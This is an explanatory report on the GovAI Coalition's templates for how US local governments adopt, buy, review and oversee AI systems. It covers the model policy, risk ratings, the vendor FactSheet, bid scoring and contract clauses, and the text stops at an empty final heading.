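# The GovAI Coalition's templates for AI policy, procurement and vendor disclosure

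## What is the GovAI Coalition, and what did it publish?

The GovAI Coalition is a group of public agencies, most of them US cities, counties and state departments, that writes and shares documents for governing artificial intelligence in government. The City of San José, California, founded it in November 2023 and supplies its staff. Since March 2024 the coalition has offered free templates that any agency can copy: a model AI policy, a handbook for carrying it out, a questionnaire for companies that sell AI, contract terms, a plan for handling incidents and guides to particular uses. The templates deal mostly with AI that an agency buys rather than builds, such as chatbots that answer residents' questions, translation software and license plate readers.

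The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization also called GovAI, is older than the GovAI Coalition and separate from it. Its director writes in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) that it was founded ten years earlier.

### The trouble with buying AI

Procurement is the formal process through which a government buys goods and services from outside companies. Typically, an agency issues a request for proposals (RFP), a public invitation to bid that states its requirements and how it will score the bids, and then signs a contract with the winner. Sometimes it buys from one named supplier without competition, which is called a sole-source purchase. Polsky and Doty (2024) argue in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* that procurement may be one of the most effective tools a government has for regulating AI, because an agency can set conditions on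 a product before buying it.

Agencies need information to use that power, and vendors hold most of it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of the coalition's vendor questionnaire, reports that most public-sector AI comes from private vendors and that agencies rely largely on what those vendors tell them when deciding whether to adopt it. The study cites Brauneis and Goodman, who analyzed open records requests to 42 US agencies and found that the agencies consistently lacked basic facts about systems they were already using, such as what data had gone into training them or which inputs drove their decisions.

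San José had the same problem in its ordinary purchasing. When its staff began asking companies about privacy, data use and bias, the answers ranged "from being incredibly helpful to radio silence," Albert Gehami, the city's privacy officer, recalls in StateScoop's *San Jose, Calif., forms nationwide government AI coalition*. Polsky and Doty describe an agency that was buying AI translation software through a competitive bid. One vendor refused to share its accuracy figure, saying it was proprietary, so the agency could not compare that product with its rivals on the measure that mattered most. Doty worked for San José on AI and helped run the coalition, so these accounts come from the buyers' side, but they fit what Brauneis and Goodman found.

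Gehami concluded that one city could not get a say on its own. Polsky and Doty argue that acting together makes economic sense because technology companies do not want to build one system for Los Angeles and another for San Francisco, and because state and local agencies make up a large share of some companies' customers. If many agencies ask the same questions, a vendor can answer once and reuse the document, while a vendor that refuses risks losing more than one sale. This is their interpretation of the market, and they give no data on how vendors respond. The argument also depends on agencies insisting on answers.

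### From a video call to the first templates

San José's staff spoke to colleagues in other governments and found they had the same complaint. According to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* web page, the city then called a meeting for the first week of November 2023, which about 50 agencies attended. By late January 2024, the number of agencies had reached 140.

Five working groups, chaired by staff from member agencies, did most of the drafting. They covered policy, vendor agreements, incident response, use cases and a vendor registry. Officials from TriMet, the Portland, Oregon area's transit authority, and the City of Long Beach led the work on contract terms, while San Diego's Jonathan Behnke led the incident plan. No single group was responsible for the vendor questionnaire, called the AI FactSheet. *Government AI Coalition* (2024), the GovAI Coalition's slides for a January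 meeting, shows the whole membership working toward a common first version, because the registry would consist of completed FactSheets. Only government agencies took part in this phase. Members commented on the drafts, and the coalition scheduled votes on them for February 29.

The coalition published the templates and an open letter on March 13, 2024. As outlined in January, the letter would publicly commit the members to responsible AI, demand greater accountability from vendors through the FactSheet, the standard contract clauses and the registry, and ask other policymakers to adopt the coalition's policy documents or something similar. StateScoop described the published letter as a plan to bring together officials, policymakers and industry and give local governments a voice in how AI develops.

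The coalition produced the templates in just four months. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), an overview released with the templates, credits working group members and chairs who put in hundreds of hours outside their normal jobs, and a San José team of five. These volunteers were writing documents they would have to use themselves. The coalition planned from the start to issue a second version within a year.

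### Who runs it

San José presides over the coalition, and its chief information officer, Khaled Tawfik, chairs the board. The other board members are the cities of Bellevue, Long Beach, San Antonio, San Diego and St. Paul, the Colorado Department of Revenue, and TriMet. Universities, nonprofits and companies can join, but only government agencies can vote in board elections or sit on the board. Academics and civil society members may co-chair committees, according to the coalition's *Join the Coalition* page. Vendors must complete a FactSheet to join, Kuehnert and colleagues report.

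After the templates were published, standing committees replaced the working groups. In slides for a June 2024 meeting, the GovAI Coalition (2024) listed six: adoption support, policy, use cases, the registry, external affairs and cooperative purchasing, in which several agencies buy under a shared contract. Vendors could not attend the purchasing committee. By August 2025, the GovAI Coalition's (2025) chart showed committees for readiness and adoption, data governance, procurement, industry relations, use cases and community engagement, with San José's staff handling operations. The chart no longer included the policy committee, which had been in charge of revising the templates.

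On April 7, 2026, San José's city council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. In Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*, Tawfik estimates that obtaining tax-exempt status will take about nine months, which would mean early 2027, with an interim fiscal sponsor until then. The main reason for the change is money. According to a city memo quoted by San José Spotlight, foundations had shown interest but were reluctant to give while the coalition remained government-backed. The Packard Foundation is paying for the change with a $150,000 grant. Behnke, who sits on the board, told San José Spotlight that a nonprofit could employ dedicated staff, whereas the coalition now depends on volunteers. According to a news report on ArcaMax, government officials will still make up the board, but no city will have a reserved seat,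 and members will serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their cities.

### The documents and the "0 to 90" framework

The coalition arranges its documents under five questions that an official new to AI might ask, and calls this arrangement a way to take an agency's AI governance "from 0 to 90." The table lists the documents by their current names, with the 2024 name in parentheses where it differs.

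| Document | Who in the agency uses it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy | Leadership | How do I prepare my agency to use and govern AI? |
| AI Governance Handbook (AI Policy Manual) | The agency's "AI expert" | How do I prepare my agency to use and govern AI? |
| Use case guides | The AI expert, with the departments | What can I do with AI that adds value? |
| AI FactSheet, which the vendor fills in | Purchasing and legal staff | Who can I work with for good, responsible AI solutions? |
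| AI Registry (Vendor Registry) | Purchasing and legal staff | Who can I work with for good, responsible AI solutions? |
| Vendor Agreement | Purchasing and legal staff | How do I ensure vendors follow my expectations? |
| AI Incident Response Plan | Cybersecurity staff | How do I prepare for when things go wrong? |

The GovAI Coalition's two-page *AI Governance Starter Guide* turns the framework into seven steps. After reading the framework, an agency finds people to cover five roles: cybersecurity, legal matters, purchasing, technology leadership, and AI expertise. It then agrees on its AI Policy with its leaders, including the "red lines," or uses of AI it will not allow. The coalition supplies a draft email for asking departments, especially public safety, whether they already use AI in any of these ways. Next, the agency gives each document to the person responsible for it, looks for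 useful applications of AI, trains its staff, and shares its finished policy with other members.

The steps suit small governments because existing staff fill the roles and one person can hold several. The AI expert can be a data manager or privacy officer with no background in AI, as long as they are willing to learn. This keeps the cost of starting low, but the person who judges a vendor's technical answers may be learning the subject on the job.

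This guide puts more emphasis on using AI than its 2024 predecessor, the GovAI Coalition's *How to start governing & using AI*. The earlier guide had separate steps for checking prohibited uses and for setting up a standing group that would meet regularly to oversee AI. The revised guide moves the check to a note under the policy step and drops the standing group, though the handbook still provides for one. It also adds steps on finding applications and training staff.

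The 2025 revision also turned the AI Policy Manual into the AI Governance Handbook. The Vendor Registry had already become the AI Registry by June 2024. The GovAI Coalition's August 2025 list of updated templates includes an online Algorithmic Impact Assessment form, on which the department that wants a system describes its planned use and risks. It also includes a second FactSheet, for service providers, which would suit a case the coalition raises in a footnote to its *AI Governance Handbook* (2025). A consultant hired to write a report or analyze data may use AI on an agency's behalf even though the agency never set out to buy any, and the coalition advises agencies to ask about this.

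The coalition also offers purchasing aids alongside the templates, including a buyer's guide to generative AI tools, a guide to measuring AI performance, and a Contract Hub where agencies can find AI contracts that other governments have signed and may be able to share.

### The link to federal guidance

In its March 2024 overview, the coalition says it "intentionally aligned" the templates with three pieces of federal guidance. One is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body. Any organization can use this voluntary framework, which divides the work of handling AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The other two are President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and a draft memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office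 that oversees how those agencies operate.

Only the NIST framework remains in the form the coalition cited. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) finalized its draft as memorandum M-24-10 on March 28, 2024, two weeks after the coalition's launch. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, and that April OMB replaced M-24-10 with a new memorandum, M-25-21.

A companion memorandum on buying AI came out the same month and is available in AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025). Some of its concerns overlap with the coalition's. It directs federal agencies to get enough information from vendors to assess high-impact uses, and to secure the right to monitor how a system performs after purchase. Its other priorities include buying American and avoiding dependence on a single supplier.

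The revised templates draw on the NIST framework. In the 2025 handbook, the coalition aligns its approach to risk with the framework but notes that it does not explain how to evaluate the risk of a given system, so the coalition supplies its own method. The handbook's instructions for reviewing AI cite neither the 2023 order nor the OMB memorandum, M-24-10. But the definition of a high-risk system as one that is potentially "rights-impacting or safety-impacting" still uses the memorandum's categories. The memorandum that replaced M-24-10 uses a single category, "high-impact" AI.

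The federal reversal changes little in law for cities and counties, because the order and the memoranda directed federal agencies and local governments could choose whether to follow them. But officials can no longer say that the templates match current White House policy, a claim that may have helped persuade city councils to adopt them.

### What legal force the templates have

The templates are voluntary and have no legal force until an agency adopts them. The coalition has no power over its members or vendors. It invites policymakers to "borrow, edit, and adopt" the documents. On its web page, it warns that they are not legal advice and tells agencies to consult their own lawyers.

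Joining the coalition does not mean an agency has adopted the templates either. At launch the coalition had more than 150 member agencies, and its goal for the following year was for 100 agencies to adopt at least some policy or practice from the templates. A vendor contracting with a member has to meet the standard clauses only if the member has put them into its contract, though Polsky and Doty wrote in the launch month that vendors contracting with members would have to meet them.

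The AI Policy takes effect when an agency's governing body, such as a city council or board of supervisors, approves it. The Vendor Agreement binds a company once the agency attaches it to a contract that both sides sign. The agency can rewrite either document first. The handbook has many bracketed blanks for the agency's name, its officials and its review schedule, and the coalition tells agencies to write their own list of prohibited uses, so two cities that say they use the templates may have quite different rules.

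## How does an agency use the templates to approve and oversee an AI system?

An agency starts by adopting the AI Policy, which sets its rules and names the officials who enforce them. Staff then use the AI Governance Handbook to review each proposed system and follow the AI Incident Response Plan if a system causes harm.

### The AI Policy

The current template is the GovAI Coalition's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025). It covers every AI system used by an agency or on its behalf, and applies to employees, contractors and volunteers. It opens with eight principles: human-centered design, security and safety, privacy, transparency, equity, accountability, effectiveness, and workforce empowerment (helping staff learn to use AI in their jobs). The principles are broad. Equity, for example, means that AI systems "support equitable outcomes for everyone," but the policy includes no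 test of what counts as equitable.

The policy requires the agency to review AI systems for risk, get technical documentation from vendors through the AI FactSheet, put its AI requirements into contracts and follow an incident plan. The chief information officer appoints a chief AI officer, who coordinates the reviews. The 2024 version of the template, the GovAI Coalition's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, suggests in its comments that an agency without a chief AI officer give the job to its privacy or security officer. Departments check their own compliance at least once a year, and the executive office, such as a city manager's, can order a department to change or stop its use of AI.

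The template also bans six uses of AI:

- real-time and covert biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd without people's knowledge
- reading emotions from people's faces or body movements
- fully automated decisions that substantially affect people and have no meaningful human oversight
- social scoring, which means tracking and classifying people by their behavior, social position or personal traits
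- manipulating people's thinking or behavior
- autonomous weapons

These are only samples, and the 2024 comments recommend that each agency define every use on its own list. The drafters' example definition of biometric identification covers only "live" identification, so a city that adopted it could still run facial recognition on recorded video.

The 2025 template adds an optional clause that lets the chief AI officer excuse staff from the policy's controls by documenting the exception. In an emergency, a department director can approve a use of AI and send it to the chief AI officer for review within 30 days. The clause does not exclude prohibited uses, so an agency that copies it unchanged may let one official permit something the policy bans.

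Before adopting the policy, an agency fills in its officials' titles, its existing security, privacy and data policies, its public records law and its prohibited uses. The chief information officer signs the policy and, if the agency's rules require it, sends it to the council or board for final approval.

The policy also requires the agency to stop using a system if the chief AI officer finds that it no longer benefits residents, unless the city manager or council grants an exception. The agency can phase the system out if a sudden stop would disrupt services.

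### Which systems need a review

The policy takes its definition of AI from federal law, and purchasing staff may find it hard to apply to a product brochure. In the handbook, the GovAI Coalition gives them three simpler questions:

- Does the product use data to make predictions, offer recommendations or insights, or reach decisions?
- Does it help people make decisions, or make decisions in their place?
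- Does the vendor's marketing describe it with terms like "personalized," "tailored" or "adaptive"?

If the answer to any question is yes, the agency should treat the product as AI. That includes a lot of software, even ordinary reporting tools that draw "insights" from data, but not all of it necessarily needs a full review. The coalition says agencies should always review predictive policing, license plate readers, facial recognition, and systems that automate a decision people would normally review. They should also review any AI purchase large enough to require an RFP, and any AI that connects to public services, such as translation for a city's non-emergency 311 line. Reviews are optional for video recommendations on the agency's YouTube channel and for software that only follows fixed rules, such as a tax calculator.

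### The seven steps of the AI Review

1. Proposal. A department that wants an AI system submits a procurement request and describes the system's purpose, its data and the benefits of automating the task. A vendor's update to an existing product can also start a review.
2. Risk analysis. The chief AI officer rates the system as low, medium or high risk. Medium- and high-risk systems need a full review.
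3. Assessment. The department fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment form, and the vendor fills in the AI FactSheet.
4. Public engagement. If the system poses a significant risk or is of particular public interest, the chief AI officer meets residents in person, especially those who would struggle to comment online because of language or poor internet access.
5. Final review. The chief AI officer and other technology staff approve the proposal, reject it or ask for changes. Riskier proposals may also need the city council's approval.
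6. Pre-launch preparation. The agency adds the system to a public online inventory, publishes the two completed forms and trains the staff who will use it. For riskier systems it also writes a Data Usage Protocol, which sets out what staff may use the technology for, what data it may collect and how long the agency keeps that data.
7. Monitoring. The vendor submits a new FactSheet when an update materially changes its answers, and the department may have to report on the system's performance.

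Residents may have little information about the system in step 4, because the agency publishes the forms only after it has approved the system. The coalition tells agencies to work residents' comments into the Data Usage Protocol, which governs how staff use the system. The coalition does not explain how much those comments should count in the decision to buy.

Monitoring requirements have loosened since 2024. Under the GovAI Coalition's 2024 *AI Policy Manual*, a Data Usage Protocol required the department to submit a usage report every year. Under the 2025 handbook, a protocol "may require" a report, and the agency chooses how often, although the handbook's summary still describes annual reporting.

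### How the chief AI officer rates risk

The rating depends on whether the people affected can opt out and how severe the harm could be. The coalition breaks severity into five components: the type of output, the level of human oversight, the area of life affected, how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. For example, the 2024 manual ranks a decision as riskier than a forecast, a system with no oversight as riskier than one that needs a person to act, and an effect on civil rights as worse than an effect on recreation. The 2025 text leaves these examples out.

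The coalition also describes typical systems at each level, summarized here.

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people opt out? | They choose to opt in | Yes, but the system enrolls them automatically | No |
| Who decides? | The system only provides information | The system makes suggestions and a person decides | The system decides, with little or no human involvement |
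| Effects | Reversible and usually short-term | Temporary effects on quality of life | Major effects on matters such as jobs, health care or criminal justice |
| What does the agency know? | The system's accuracy and how it stores data safely | Most of the accuracy figures, but not how it stores data | Nothing documented about how it handles personal data |
| Example | Software that matches people to appointment slots | Software that suggests jobs to candidates while human recruiters make the hiring decisions | Software that recommends criminal sentences based on past cases |

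### A chatbot for welfare applicants

Rating a system's risk can be hard, and the coalition gives the example of a chatbot that runs on ChatGPT and tells residents how to apply for welfare programs. The coalition says that whether the chatbot is medium or high risk depends heavily on the context and needs the judgment of someone who knows the subject.

Residents can opt out if they can still phone or visit a caseworker, but not if the chatbot has replaced the phone line. The chatbot gives information and makes no decisions, which suggests a lower rating. But staff probably won't check each answer before a resident reads it, and a wrong answer about eligibility or a deadline could cost a family money for food or rent. The family might be able to apply again but still lose the benefits for the months it missed.

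When the risk level is unclear, the coalition advises choosing the higher one and doing a full review. This matters most for a system that could be low or medium risk, because the rating decides whether it needs a full review. The chatbot needs one whether it is rated medium or high. A high rating makes public outreach and a council vote more likely, but does not stop the agency from buying the chatbot.

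The department then fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment form. It has to explain why it chose automation, what alternatives it considered and how the agency can test the chatbot before launch. For this chatbot, the form's other questions would include:

- How will residents know that they are talking to a chatbot?
- How could a resident find out that an answer was wrong, and correct or appeal it?
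- Could the chatbot affect people's economic status, or protected groups such as older people and people with disabilities?
- How does it work with screen readers?
- Who has the authority to stop it, and how would the agency keep helping applicants without it?

The department must also choose one of four options to describe how independently the system works, ranging from no human intervention to recommendations that a person must act on. The 2025 version of the form adds questions about privacy, misuse and whether residents have complained about the technology.

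These questions would bring out most of what could go wrong with the chatbot. But the department that wants the system answers them, and it has a reason to play down the problems. The handbook includes no scoring for the form, so the check depends on the chief AI officer being willing to challenge a colleague's answers.

If the agency approves the chatbot, it will also depend on the vendor to report changes. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, can update the underlying model, and the new version may answer the same question differently. The vendor has to notice the change, decide that it is material and send a new FactSheet.

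### Where the risk levels are hard to apply

The descriptions of the three risk levels mix the stakes of a use with the quality of its safeguards. Suppose the vendor of sentencing software has measured its accuracy, documented its data and explained its results, and a judge makes every decision. The documentation fits the description of low risk and the judge's role fits that of medium risk, but a mistake could keep someone in prison for years. The coalition lists sentencing software as high risk, which seems right, but an official who used only the descriptions could rate it lower.

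Some of the examples are also debatable. The low-risk list includes software that builds "a comprehensive profile of a client" from data someone has entered. In a child protection office, such a profile could contain sensitive information and influence what happens to a family.

The order of the steps makes the rating harder. The chief AI officer needs to know a system's accuracy and data handling to assign it a level in step 2, but the forms that ask about these come in step 3. Until then, the officer has only the material that the department already holds. Defaulting to the higher level helps, but it means more full reviews for agencies with few staff. A simpler fix would be to rate the stakes first and consider the safeguards later, when deciding whether to approve the system.

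A team from the Paragon Fellowship, a program in which students work on technology policy for governments, tried to make the rating more precise. The team reviewed the 2024 manual and proposed a standard method with "concrete indicators" of risk. It intended San José and the coalition's other members to use the method both when buying a system and afterward.

### Guides for planning a project and measuring performance

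The use case guides help a department decide whether a project is worth proposing. In the GovAI Coalition's template, *GovAI Use Case*, the department states the problem in one sentence, then describes the kind of AI, the expected benefits, the people to involve, the risks, the data and the possible biases. It also lists the costs of starting, running and ending the project. Departments can leave sections blank at first and add results later, so that other agencies can learn from them.

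San José's completed *GovAI Use Case* describes a pilot that put cameras on parking enforcement vehicles to find potholes, illegal dumping, graffiti, parking violations, tent encampments and vehicles that people live in. The pilot was to run for six to ten weeks from December 2023. The city concluded that detection was possible but the model needed more training data from different parts of the city. City staff also identified a risk of bias, because the system might mark older cars as abandoned more often and older cars may be more common in poorer areas.

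Other answers are less complete. The city estimated that the project would need ten full-time staff, but it gave the savings only as a placeholder, "x amount of time and y amount of money." The template suggests involving the people a system affects, but the city listed only its transportation, technology and legal staff. The city's risk section covers missed potholes and stolen images of residents, but not what might happen to people living in tents or vehicles after the system correctly detects them.

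Once a department has a product in mind, the GovAI Coalition's *Guide to Measuring AI Performance* (2024) helps it interpret the vendor's figures. The guide recommends asking whether the system makes more false positives (reporting something that isn't there) or more false negatives (missing something that is). For a system that counts hikers for safety purposes, mistaking a few deer for people is acceptable, but the system should rarely miss a person. Gunshot detection needs to keep both kinds of error low.

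Accuracy alone can hide these errors. Suppose a system picks up 1,000 loud noises, ten of which are gunshots. It reports 12 gunshots, eight of which are real, and correctly ignores 986 noises. Its accuracy is therefore 99.4%, within the guide's "good" range of 85% to 100%. But its precision, the share of its reports that are right, is only 67%, and its recall, the share of real gunshots that it finds, is 80%. Its F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, is 0.73, which the guide rates as "ok."

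For a chatbot that answers questions, the coalition suggests measuring whether its statements are accurate and relevant. The coalition sets no target for either, so the department has to decide how many wrong answers it can accept. The department can also check the reading level. San José requires public communications to be at or below an eighth-grade level, or a third-grade level in emergencies. The guide also warns about drift, a decline in performance over time. The welfare chatbot could drift if the eligibility rules change and it keeps giving the old ones.

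### What happens when a system causes harm

The GovAI Coalition's 2024 template *AI Incident Response Plan* defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property, reputation, the agency, or the technical integrity of the environment where it uses the system. The harm can be minor, such as a small expense that is easy to repay. If there is a plausible argument that harm occurred, the response team should lean toward finding that it did.

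A near harm is an event in which AI could easily have caused harm, but something outside the system, other than a safeguard against that harm, prevented it. For example, it is a near harm if the welfare chatbot gives a resident the wrong deadline and a neighbor happens to correct it, but not if an employee whose job is to check the chatbot's answers catches the mistake. An agency that counts only harms and near harms could therefore miss how often its safeguards catch errors.

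Six kinds of event require a report to the response team's leader when they have allegedly caused harm or near harm:

- the system's accuracy is declining
- someone finds or suspects bias
- human oversight has failed
- the system has stopped producing the expected results
- someone suspects or demonstrates harm to people's livelihood, which in the plan includes civil rights and health care
- someone discovers that a public AI model has trained on the agency's confidential data

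The leader decides whether the event needs a response and at what level. A low-risk incident involves minor errors that do not affect anyone's livelihood, and the team can usually solve it without a meeting. A medium-risk incident involves frequent errors or gaps in oversight, usually in less critical areas such as recreation, and the chief information officer joins the response. A high-risk incident affects critical areas such as civil rights, health care or employment, and the agency's leaders, elected officials and public relations staff join the response. A chatbot error that made families lose their benefits would probably be high-risk.

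The coalition took the plan's five phases from a NIST guide to computer security incidents, and the City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan* (2024) uses the same ones:

1. Preparation. The team trains, holds a practice exercise at least once a year and arranges backups for critical systems.
2. Detection and analysis. The leader declares an incident, and the team starts gathering records and involves the agency's lawyers.
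3. Containment. The team limits the damage and preserves evidence.
4. Eradication and recovery. The team finds the root cause, pauses the affected systems and tests them before putting them back into use.
5. Post-incident activity. Staff review what happened and whether the agency should change its policies.

The 2024 plan sets no deadlines for these steps. It tells the team to start gathering data "immediately" but gives no time limit for stopping a harmful system, and it leaves public disclosure to the team's discretion. The August 2025 list of templates (GovAI Coalition, 2025) includes an updated plan but does not describe the changes.

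The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics (ODGA) sets a much stricter timetable. Staff have one hour for the immediate response and four hours to assess and contain the problem. The agency then has five business days to investigate, ten to fix the problem and 20 to review its response. If inaccurate personal information from an AI system has affected decisions, the agency must notify the people concerned within 48 hours.

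The playbook also makes some incidents easier to classify by basing severity on the number of people whose personal information the agency has exposed to an unauthorized AI system. One to nine people is medium severity, 10 to 99 is high and 100 or more is critical. This works less well for the welfare chatbot, which could mislead thousands of people without exposing anyone's data. Under the one-hour step, though, staff would still have to tell the official responsible for the chatbot, who should shut it down if possible when its wrong answers are causing material harm.

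## What do the templates ask of vendors?

Vendors describe their AI systems on the AI FactSheet, but filling it in does not by itself commit them to any level of performance. In a competitive bid, they also answer an expert's questions. If their contract includes the Vendor Agreement, they take on legal duties.

### The AI FactSheet

The coalition calls the FactSheet the "nutrition facts" of an AI system. In writing it, the coalition drew heavily on IBM Research's AI FactSheets 360 project. The *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, the version the coalition uses for the AI Registry, credits that project in a footnote. The form also resembles model cards, short documents in which AI developers describe a model's intended uses and limits.

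The table summarizes the main part of the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*.

| Topic | What the vendor describes |
|---|---|
| Purpose and intended domain | Each function of the system, its settings and defaults, and the field it is meant for |
| Training and test data | The data behind the system, how often the vendor adds more, and the conditions of its tests |
| Model and updates | The type of model, its inputs and outputs, how often it changes, and whether customers can stay on the old version |
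| Performance | The metrics, the current results and how a customer can monitor them |
| Bias | Any biases in the system and how it handles them |
| Robustness and limits | How it handles unusual cases, when it works best and worst, and what errors it makes |
| Explanation | How it explains its predictions, and whether staff and the people affected can understand its results |
| Law and data protection | Relevant local, state or industry rules, and the vendor's security standards and certifications |

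Some of the questions are hard to answer vaguely, such as "Was all training data legally obtained and its use fully licensed?" Others, such as "What conditions does the model perform poorly under?", ask the vendor to admit weaknesses. But the vendor chooses which performance metrics to report, and that choice can greatly affect how well the model appears to perform.

The coalition's sample FactSheet, which it took from IBM, describes a system that identifies sounds in audio clips. The system's area under the curve is 0.968 out of 1, so if you pick one clip that contains a certain sound and one that doesn't, it will score the first higher about 97% of the time. Its mean average precision is only 0.357 out of 1. This metric falls when clips without the sound rank above clips with it, which can happen often when the sound is rare. If a vendor reported only the 0.968, the figure would be accurate,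 but a purchasing officer might think the system was nearly perfect.

The data protection question asks only which standards the vendor meets and which certifications it holds, such as those for health or criminal justice data. No question directly asks where the vendor will store the agency's data or whether it will train future models on what staff type into the system. The registry version has no data protection question.

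The FactSheet ends with an impact questionnaire. The vendor explains how it monitors the system, whether a person can override the results, how it manages bias, how agencies can report problems, and how people with disabilities can use the product. The vendor also states whether anyone has studied the system's bias or accuracy and whether the agency can see the study. The last question covers the vendor's responsible AI strategy.

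The sample's answers to these questions set a low standard. The fictional vendor describes a web portal with reports on "transit performance" when asked how agencies can report bias or poor performance, although its product classifies sounds. It says users can look at the performance metrics when asked how it manages bias, which leaves that work to the customer. Other answers are more useful because they are candid. The vendor admits that it hasn't evaluated one potential bias and that its model is largely a "black box," so an agency would know what to test before buying.

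### Who sees the answers

In an RFP, each vendor submits a completed FactSheet with its bid. In other purchases, the vendor fills it in during the AI Review. Vendors can also submit one to the AI Registry without being asked, so that an agency can read it before talks begin. The GovAI Coalition describes this as a way for vendors to signal their commitment to responsible AI.

Member agencies can use the registry to compare products and to share with each other their experiences of vendors. The GovAI Coalition's January 2024 plan would also have added outside market research and examples of how agencies had used each product. The plan included an approval step before publication, but the overview released that March describes no check on whether a vendor's answers are true. A listing therefore shows that the vendor has filled in the form, and agencies' own reviews may be better evidence of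 how well the product works.

The coalition aimed to have 100 FactSheets in the registry by September 2024 and 200 by March 2025, but in August 2025 the GovAI Coalition (2025) reported "50+" FactSheets.

Vendors can expect the public to see what they write. The GovAI Coalition warns on the registry version that it may publish the answers, and agencies that follow the AI Governance Handbook post the FactSheets of approved systems online. Public records laws may also cover bids, so the coalition tells agencies to inform vendors in advance what the agencies plan to disclose or have to disclose.

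In January 2024, the coalition was still asking whether each new version of a product would need a new FactSheet. The handbook requires one only after a material change.

### How agencies score bids

The GovAI Coalition's handbook includes a protocol for RFPs:

1. The agency sets minimum requirements that a vendor must meet to be considered.
2. It publishes the blank FactSheet with the RFP and requires every bidder to complete it.
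3. An expert on the subject asks the vendors further questions, and the agency scores the answers.

The questions come in ten groups: system overview, training data and model, operations, performance, ethics, reliability, explanation, monitoring and correction, studies, and user feedback. Many repeat the FactSheet, but some cover things it leaves out. For example, the expert asks where the vendor stores prompts and outputs, whether it uses them for future versions of the model, and whether the training data represents the communities the system covers. To help members of a purchasing panel who have no technical background, each group also has a question for the vendor to answer in plain language, such as "In simple terms, how well does your AI system perform?"

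Agencies can add questions about a particular use. For live translation, the coalition suggests asking how well the product performs in each required language, how long the delay is, and how well it handles slang and people talking over each other. Results for each language matter because a good average could hide poor translation into Tagalog or Vietnamese.

The coalition recommends scores from zero to five but describes only one to five, so it is unclear what would earn a zero. Washington, DC, borrowed many of the questions and defines a zero. Under the DC Office of Contracting and Procurement's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025), a bid gets a zero on any factor that it doesn't address or where it has major deficiencies that the vendor can't correct.

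In several groups, the coalition's scores depend mostly on how well the vendor explains its system. Detailed information about the training data can earn a five even if the data is poor. On ethics, a vendor that identifies its system's biases and handles them thoroughly gets a five, while one that doesn't acknowledge any bias gets a one. This rewards honesty, but also good writing. The protocol doesn't include a test of the product, so the expert may have little to check the answers against.

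Simply adding up the ten scores can also mislead an agency. Suppose two vendors bid to supply the welfare chatbot. One gets a two for performance, which the coalition describes as "subpar," and fives for everything else, for a total of 47. The other gets a five for performance and fours for everything else, for a total of 41, so it loses to a vendor whose chatbot performs worse.

The coalition leaves the scoring method to each agency, so an agency can give performance more weight or set a minimum score for it. DC awards up to 75 points for technical quality and up to 25 for price. If a technical factor is worth 40 points, a rating of four out of five earns 32.

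### The Vendor Agreement

An agency's legal, purchasing and technology staff adapt the Vendor Agreement template. The purchasing officer includes it in the RFP so that vendors can see the terms before they bid. According to the GovAI Coalition's January 2024 slides, the working group that wrote it wanted to give agencies "more teeth on AI-specific issues." The template leaves general privacy and cybersecurity terms to separate documents.

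The January draft had a section on risk mitigation and 11 headings for the vendor's duties. By March, the GovAI Coalition was describing ten provisions in a summary that named five of them: performance, algorithmic bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. The coalition added that vendors must submit a FactSheet and keep it up to date, a requirement that probably corresponds to the draft heading "review." The summary doesn't mention explainability, notice, process, ongoing monitoring or training, so it isn't clear which heading the coalition dropped or merged. It also doesn't give the wording of the clauses or the agency's remedies. The coalition has since updated the agreement, but its August 2025 list doesn't describe the changes.

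DC's contract addendum shows how clauses like these can work. It has 10 of the coalition's 11 draft headings, in the same order, and covers incident response separately. DC probably adapted the coalition's text, although the addendum cites no source and its wording may differ from the coalition's. The table lists the duties in DC's version.

| Heading in the coalition's draft | What the vendor must do under DC's addendum |
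|---|---|
| Review | Confirm that the FactSheet is accurate, and update it every year and within 30 days of a substantive change to the system |
| Performance | Give DC a way to monitor performance, and report the system's accuracy |
| Algorithmic bias | Provide evidence that it manages bias effectively for the planned use, and explain how it assesses bias |
| Human oversight | Make it possible for a person to evaluate and override the system's outputs |
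| Explainability | Explain how the system produces its outputs, including the factors and data sources behind them |
| Notice | Tell users or the people whose data it handles about the system, if DC requires this |
| Incident response | Investigate suspected AI incidents at DC's request and report the findings promptly |
| Process | Follow local, state and federal law on access to data |
| Ongoing monitoring | Check regularly for violations of these requirements, correct them and tell DC promptly |
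| Training | Make suitable training available to the staff who use the system |
| Auditing | Let DC inspect relevant work and documents, and help with the audit at no extra cost |

DC adds four clauses on data security, confidentiality, retention and deletion.

Some duties need more detail before a vendor can carry them out. For example, it isn't obvious what overriding an output would mean for the welfare chatbot, because residents read its answers immediately. Before signing, the agency should decide what it would accept, such as a tool that lets staff correct a wrong answer for future users or a chatbot that passes difficult questions to a caseworker.

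DC has strong remedies. Any failure to comply with the addendum is a material breach, which usually allows the other side to end the contract. DC can also order the vendor to stop using an AI system immediately. If the vendor doesn't resolve an incident promptly, DC can give it ten days to fix the problem by changing the system, limiting what it does or replacing it with something that doesn't use AI. The vendor must then show that the system is ready to use again or accept that it isn't suitable.

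The vendor also has to defend DC against legal claims by other people and cover the costs, even if DC's own negligence contributed to the harm. A large city may be able to insist on this, but I expect many vendors would resist if a small city asked for it.

### When an accuracy figure becomes a promise

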